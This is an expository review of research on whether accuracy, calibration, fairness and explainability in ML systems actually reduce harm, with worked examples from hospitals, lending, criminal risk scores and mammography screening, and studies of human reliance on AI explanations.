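H is the expected harm and N is the number of decisions. The prevalence p is the share of people who have the condition, m is the share of those people whom the system misses, and f is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Each miss causes harm c₁ and each false alarm causes harm c₂. If N, p, c₁ and c₂ stay the same and neither m nor f rises, fewer errors must mean less expected harm. A single accuracy figure can't confirm that neither rate has risen, because m may rise while f falls, as happens when the hospital replaces model A with model B.

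The formula also assumes that errors cause harm and correct predictions don't. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, set out the assumptions that someone needs to get from accuracy to outcomes. They consider a hospital that has tested one model in a randomised trial and now has a more accurate version, but can't run another trial for every update. To estimate how patients would fare with the new version, they assume that:

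- a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one
- people rely more on a model that performs better, which helps patients when the model is right and hurts them when it is wrong
- the prediction doesn't change the fact it is about

These assumptions yield a range of possible values for the new model's effect. They are plausible for diagnosis, where the software's prediction doesn't change whether a scan shows pneumonia. They are much less plausible elsewhere. For example, the first assumption fails in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, for whom a correct match was worse than an incorrect one would have been.

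Greater reliance on a model can cancel out an improvement in its accuracy, even when everybody wants the system to succeed. Suppose an old model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors catch half of its errors, leaving 50. A new model is wrong in only 60 cases, but the doctors trust it more and catch just 6 of those errors, leaving 54. The new model might still be better overall, because doctors who trust it will also reject less of its correct advice, but its lower error rate alone isn't enough to establish that.

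Zhang and colleagues' assumptions have the advantage that trial data can refute some of them. For example, a researcher can look at patients for whom one model was right and another was wrong. If the patients did better with the model that was wrong, correct predictions aren't always harmless. Zhang and colleagues add that an assumption that passes such a test might still fail for a future model.

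### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A medical prognosis often changes the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die soon and the doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient is more likely to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still look accurate afterwards.

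In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

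In an invented example, half of 2,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive for six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive if treated and 20% if not.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
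| Accuracy of predicting that only the slow group survives | 60% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model predicts better prospects for a random survivor than for a random patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hospital's policy has caused 200 people to die within six months, yet both measures of the model's performance have improved. An assessor who checked only these measures would conclude that the model was working better than before.

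A model's measured accuracy can also fall because the model is helping to prevent harm. Suppose a model divides 2,000 people into a high-risk half, of whom 20% would have a heart attack without treatment, and a low-risk half, of whom 5% would. Doctors give the high-risk half a drug that cuts their rate to 10%. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but it also brings the two halves' heart attack rates closer together, so the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would be making a mistake.

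Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each case, assuming the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
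| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is more informative here, but easy to misread. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived after the change, so comparing the two figures would reveal a problem. An engineer might assume that the patients had changed and retrain the model on the new data. The retrained model would correctly predict 20% survival without treatment, giving the hospital even more reason to withhold it.

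The same paper also shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it was useless for deciding on treatment. Its predictions match survival under both the old treatment policy and the new one, so survival must be the same under both. Either the hospital treated the same people as before, or the treatment made no difference to the people whose care changed. A useful model should therefore usually stop being calibrated once people act on its predictions.

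Doctors do sometimes reserve treatment for patients with good prospects, especially when it is scarce or burdensome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, built from ordinary circumstances, involving ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, patients who have had a stem-cell transplant may all lose access to it. Their survival could then get worse, and doctors might never find out that better ECMO technology would have saved some of them.

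A decision-maker can make the wrong choice even with perfect predictions and perfect logic. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which someone correctly expects a treatment to help, then sees a perfectly calibrated prediction and wrongly concludes that the treatment doesn't help, because they have a false belief about how much treatment past patients received. Once they learn the true figure, the same prediction leads them to the right choice. Documenting how doctors treated the patients in the training data could therefore prevent harm that better calibration would not.

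In a 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise US and European drug regulators for planning to monitor mainly predictive performance. They recommend giving the model to randomly selected care-givers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. Developers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without treatment, which is what a doctor needs to know.

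### Why fairness measures conflict

Fairness is harder to connect to harm because it has several definitions, and a system often can't satisfy them all. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

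Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. The argument uses an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags. The prevalence p is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, their FPRs must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

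| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

In this invented example, a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in Group 1 as in Group 2. Lowering Group 1's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its predictive value at 60% would raise its miss rate from 40% to 85%, so the tool would miss 425 reoffenders instead of 200. In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates in this way would raise the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

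The designer can also let the predictive values differ between groups. Chouldechova found that even a small difference leaves much more freedom to bring the error rates together, so the conflict is not always severe.

The harm from unequal error rates depends on how the court uses the ratings. If a high-risk rating adds a year in custody, people who wouldn't have reoffended spend an average of 4.8 extra months in custody in Group 1 and 1.2 in Group 2. But if the court offers high-risk people help instead, the same errors give more help to Group 1. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use a different tool for roughly that purpose. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the table alone which group the system harmed.

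The data also include only the reoffending that police detect. In the figures Chouldechova cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, part of the recorded difference in prevalence comes from policing. The recorded outcome is then a proxy for reoffending, like the medical costs that some hospital software predicts in place of illness.

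A framework that requires "fairness" without naming a measure leaves open which errors an organisation should reduce and for whom. Two vendors could use different measures and both report that their tools are fair, even though the tools distribute harm quite differently.

### Delayed effects on borrowers

Fairness measures usually describe a decision at one moment. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how decisions affect people afterwards. In its main example, a bank decides who gets a loan. A borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan, it lends only to people whose chance of repayment is above 80%.

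The bank is therefore more cautious than is best for its customers. It turns down people with a 75% chance of repaying, who would on average benefit from a loan. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group could help these people. But if the rule requires too much lending, the bank will also lend to people who are likely to default.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from the disadvantaged group. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

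| Loans | Total change in the group's credit scores | Compared with the bank's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | +1,050 | |
| 40 | +1,425 | Better |
| 60 | +675 | Worse |
| 80 | −75 | Worse, and worse than no loans at all |

Demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group if it leads the bank to lend to 40% of each group, but at 80% it leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than if the bank had lent to none of its members. Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of harm can occur when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population, because the bank then sets the common lending rate mainly to suit the larger group.

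Another rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. It is often more cautious than demographic parity, but it can also do harm by leading the bank to make too many loans. Sometimes it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, but not when the ratio was ten to one. A bank facing the higher losses lends so little that it can make more additional loans that benefit borrowers. Equal opportunity didn't lower the average score in either case.

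The model assumes that rejection doesn't affect an applicant, although someone who can't borrow may lose a home or a business. It also covers only one round of lending. Including the harm of rejection would presumably make the fairness rules look better, at least for people who were likely to repay.

### Levelling down

A fairness rule can also do harm immediately. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for cases where a developer makes groups equal by worsening service for every group, or for the better-served group without helping the others.

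Their example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The figures below are invented and assume that 100 people in each group will develop lung cancer.

| | Missed among white patients | Missed among Black patients | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| After improving detection for Black patients | 10 | 20 | 30 |
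| After also making the groups equal by levelling down | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| If the developer levelled up instead | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The change from the second row to the third makes the system perfectly fair by one common measure, but only by leaving ten more white patients with undetected cancers, which returns the total to its original value.

No one would choose this outcome deliberately. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that it happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that also satisfies the fairness rule. Altering the predictions the model is least sure about changes a group's detection rate with the smallest loss of accuracy. Turning some doubtful all-clears among Black patients into alarms lowers accuracy only slightly, and turning some doubtful alarms among white patients into all-clears lowers it by just as little. Levelling up means changing predictions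 the model is surer of, which produces more false alarms and lowers accuracy further. The comparison of models A and B suggests that this trade-off would often be worthwhile for cancer.

The researchers tested two popular fair machine learning toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard examples. In the examples they present, the toolkits reached equality partly by making results worse for the better-served group. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced average detection for every group. Developers may not notice, because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which is zero whether the system misses 10 cancers in each group or 90.

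Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody. Their criticism doesn't apply when a company with ten jobs hires more women and therefore fewer men, because the men's loss makes the women's gain possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues also don't oppose measuring gaps, which can be a useful warning that a system is failing some people.

### When fairness constraints help

Fairness rules can also help the disadvantaged group, so these results don't imply that such rules are generally harmful. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a rule helps when the institution would otherwise select fewer people from that group than would be good for the group, and the rule raises the number without raising it too far. In the table of loans, any number between 20 and roughly 50 is an improvement.

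Fairness rules are also more likely to help when the institution underestimates people. Suppose the bank believes the 60 weakest applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, but the true figure is 75%. Lending to 80 of the 100 applicants would then raise the group's scores by 2,175 points in total, instead of lowering them by 75. Many defenders of fairness rules believe institutions underestimate disadvantaged groups. If they are right, the case for the rules is much stronger than it appears from the simulation.

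A rule that sets a minimum standard avoids levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", such as requiring a cancer model to detect at least 85% of cases in every group. A developer can't satisfy such a rule by making the system worse for white patients. Liu and colleagues suggest the even more direct approach of maximising the disadvantaged group's expected outcome while limiting the bank's loss of profit. This only works if the bank can predict how a loan will affect a borrower, and its predictions might be wrong.

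*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends Liu and colleagues' model and gives conditions under which fairness eventually benefits the institution too. It considers policies that look like reasonable compromises between the bank's losses and fairness when the bank chooses them. Once loans have changed the borrowers, some of these policies turn out to be bad compromises, because a fairer policy would have been at least as good for both sides and better for one.

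The result depends on the kind of fairness. If the aim is to reduce the burden on the worst-off group, the bank never has to lower any group's acceptance rate. Giving fairness enough weight then benefits the bank whenever accepting borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group now would cost it less in future than rejecting them. If the aim is equality between groups, the bank may also lend less to the advantaged group, so it benefits only if its gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other.

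But borrowers don't always benefit when the bank does. Valdrighi and colleagues found that if the bank's loss depends on accuracy, the loss can fall because people have become less able to repay. Someone who is almost certain to default is easy to classify, so predictions can improve when borrowers do worse, as with the radiotherapy patients.

A developer has to estimate a fair policy from data, which is harder for small groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that the gap between the best possible policy and one estimated from a limited sample shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the gap takes about four times as much data. Disadvantaged groups often have the least data, so a rule that would help them in theory may help them less in practice.

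### What proofs leave open

Proofs can show that accuracy, calibration or equal treatment doesn't guarantee less harm. They can also identify what an assessor should measure, such as the relative cost of misses and false alarms, the treatment policy in place before the model was introduced, or the chance of repayment at which a loan starts to help.

These mathematical results can't establish how often the link between trustworthiness and risk fails. Van Amsterdam and colleagues tried many combinations of treatment effects and found harmful self-fulfilling predictions without extreme assumptions, but the share of combinations that cause harm is not an estimate of the share of hospitals where it occurs. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, raising the bank's loss on a default from four to ten times its profit on a repaid loan changed whether demographic parity helped or harmed borrowers, and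 real banks presumably differ at least that much. Estimating the frequency requires data on what happened to actual patients, defendants and borrowers, with and without the system.

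## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Explainability is one of the easier trustworthiness properties to test, because researchers can add an explanation to a system without changing its predictions. The usual argument for explainability is that a doctor who sees why a program suspects pneumonia, for example, will understand the suggestion better, notice when it rests on bad reasoning and override it, so fewer patients will get the wrong treatment. NIST makes a similar assumption in the AI RMF, that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output.

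Any of these steps can fail. The doctor may understand the program without noticing its mistake, or notice the mistake without knowing the right diagnosis. An explanation may also simply make the doctor trust the program more. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance, and rejecting a correct one underreliance.

Suppose a program is correct in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors accept 70% of its suggestions whether they are correct or not. They accept 56 correct suggestions and catch 6 of the 20 errors. If explanations raise acceptance to 90% for both correct and incorrect suggestions, the doctors accept 72 correct suggestions but catch only 2 errors. Their decisions may be better on average, because the program is usually correct, but the explanations have made them worse at catching its errors. An experiment therefore has to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect suggestions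 separately.

### Understanding a model and correcting it

Some of the largest experiments used a model simple enough for anyone to follow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

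The formula helped people understand the model. Those who saw a version with only two factors were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight factors, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which used lower prices, based on a rough conversion of the published test statistics.

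Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some people that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without this warning, people who saw the formula did worse, as before. Among people who got the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference, and estimates were better overall.

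The researchers used large samples, registered their hypotheses in advance and replicated the main result. But they tested only one kind of model, and the participants were members of the public who received the same payment however well they did. People spending their own money on an apartment would presumably check details such as the bathrooms more carefully.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

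Experts might be better at using explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. A model gave its own estimates, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

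Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. This should have exposed the bias, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. US regulators had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. That request assumes clinicians would notice this kind of problem.

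The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss. The trial is good evidence that clinicians can't depend on heatmaps to protect them from a biased model, but it doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless.

A smaller experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, had a similar result with an ordinary model. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last improvement wasn't significant. A highlighted area shows a surgeon where the model found evidence, but the surgeon still has to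 work out what that evidence is and whether it is any good.

### Why early results looked better

Many earlier researchers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would improve their results. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were 51% accurate, the AI was 87% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 75% accurate, so they would have done better to copy the AI every time.

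Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, while other groups also saw explanations. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score were 89% accurate, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's choice were 88% accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

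The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing such obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

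Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have become more suspicious of the AI without getting better at finding the right answer.

### Explanations from language models

The older explanations were mostly formulas, heatmaps or highlighted words. A language model instead writes fluent paragraphs supporting its answer, even when the answer is wrong. Some models also generate a reasoning trace, a long stretch of working before the final answer, which companies often summarize for users. This text doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

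Two experiments measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers when the answers came with different kinds of supporting text. In both, half of the model's answers were wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

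| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
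| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people found the wrong answers plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. When people saw both an explanation and links, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw neither, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the protection from the links.

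Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", though their figures for reasoning traces are more favourable. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so people's judgements were as accurate overall as with two-sided arguments. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers (25 people judging four each), so the apparent seven-point benefit of two-sided arguments could easily be chance.

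Readers also overlook some kinds of flaws much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture and a model's written reasoning about a moral situation, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had added contradictions or invented details to some of the texts and removed steps from others. People reported an error in 69% of the texts with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with missing steps. They also reported errors in 16% of the texts that had none, so the 39% figure overstates how well they detected missing steps.

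Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in models' ordinary reasoning. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds that people reported an error by roughly 40%, but it hardly changed how much they said they trusted the system. A company would therefore not have discovered the problem by asking its users whether they trusted the explanations.

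### When checking is cheap

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a task where people can check them at a glance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In five studies with 731 people, they asked participants which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

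The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in a large maze of 50 by 50 squares, which takes a long time to solve unaided. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no effect (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76).

Writing out the same path as "left, up, right" and so on didn't help, because following the directions took too much work. When the researchers instead coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also relied on wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

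These results explain several failures elsewhere. Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, so the path is effectively a proof. A heatmap of an X-ray doesn't prove whether a patient has pneumonia, and a doctor may find it as hard to interpret as the X-ray. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves in ways a reader could easily notice. One claimed that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation.

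Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, provide more evidence that the effect of explanations depends on the task. On LSAT questions, people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. Those who saw explanations also followed more of the AI's correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% without explanations. The AI's accuracy was 60%, so they did more than defer to it.

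Explanations didn't help on visual puzzles. In a study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but left accuracy about the same (48.8%). The results may differ because a reader can test each step of a verbal argument but has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into the picture, as with the written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this. The LSAT groups had only 20 people each, and Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from expert-written explanations on the same kind of test, so the LSAT result needs repeating with more people.

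### Committing to an answer first

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price every apartment before they saw the model. With this change, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Making an estimate first probably forced people to look at the apartment itself.

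*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tests several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people reject correct advice more often.

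That cost matters more when the AI is usually right. Suppose it is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a forcing design raises the rejection rate by 10 percentage points for wrong suggestions and 3 points for right ones. People then reject 5 more wrong suggestions and about 28 more right ones. The design reduces harm only if accepting a wrong suggestion is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may be true when the error is a drug overdose but probably isn't when it is a misspelling.

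Another approach is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians worked alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions removed. Removing them reduced the damage from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more cases that needed attention. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and added some deliberate mistakes for realism. A hospital wouldn't have the diagnoses in advance, so it might withhold the wrong predictions more often.

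Showing people arguments for both sides may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and there was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

### Whether people and AI beat the better of the two

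Organisations often add a human reviewer to an AI system on the assumption that the two will catch each other's errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a difference of about 2 points.

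Adding the AI improved results on tasks where people outperformed it, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks will presumably fall into the second group.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

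Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations. Because the comparison is with people working alone, explanations could produce this result just by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are, which was Bansal and colleagues' objection to the early experiments. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test further. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons.

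A human reviewer could lower accuracy and still reduce harm by preventing a few serious errors while adding more minor ones. Most experiments give every error the same weight, so their results would show this reviewer making decisions worse.

### Decisions, harm and debugging

A randomized experiment can show that an explanation changed people's decisions, but it remains an assumption that those decisions would lead to harm. No patient received treatment based on decisions made in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. In a hospital, a colleague or a blood test might reveal that a pneumonia diagnosis was wrong, or the patient might spend days on the wrong drugs.

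Laboratory conditions also differ from ordinary use in ways that could affect the results in either direction. Researchers make the AI wrong in 16% to 50% of cases so that they have enough errors to study. In ordinary use, people who have seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may check the next one less carefully. On the other hand, a doctor has stronger reasons to be careful than a participant paid a few cents per maze. Much of the evidence on explanations comes from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Twenty-minute sessions also can't reveal slow changes, such as the loss of skill that researchers have reported among endoscopists who use AI.

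The largest gap is that these experiments test people who use a model's output, while developers and auditors use explanations to examine the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew that their model would misprice an apartment with three bathrooms because they could see in its formula how much it added for each bathroom, though the same formula hindered participants who were pricing the apartment. Likewise, a developer who saw heatmaps of bones across hundreds of X-rays could conclude that the pneumonia model was detecting age, and fix it before any clinician used it.

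Explanations might therefore reduce harm even if they never help doctors with individual patients. Testing this would require a different experiment, in which researchers give auditors models with hidden flaws, some with explanations and some without, and count how many flaws the auditors find. For now, an organisation that records its system as "explainable" should at least specify who will use the explanations and which errors those people have shown they can find with them.

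## Outcome studies of AI systems in medicine and driving

Outcome studies count harm, such as deaths, crashes or cancers that screening missed, whereas experiments on explanations measure people's decisions. Outcome studies can therefore show whether harm falls when a system's accuracy improves. Most come from medicine and road traffic, where hospitals and police already record harm.

A count of harm means little without a comparison. The best comparison comes from a randomised trial, which assigns people at random to get the system or not, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. Such trials are rare for AI. More often, researchers compare groups of patients or drivers that may differ in more than whether they used the system.

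### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and helped them spot tumours. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0.

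The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). This number is close to a direct measure of harm, because the women had left screening believing they were healthy.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
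| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the AI did not make screening much worse, but weaker evidence that it reduced harm.

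The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of only 11. With 11 fewer interval cancers but no additional cancers found at screening, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 76%, not 80.5%.

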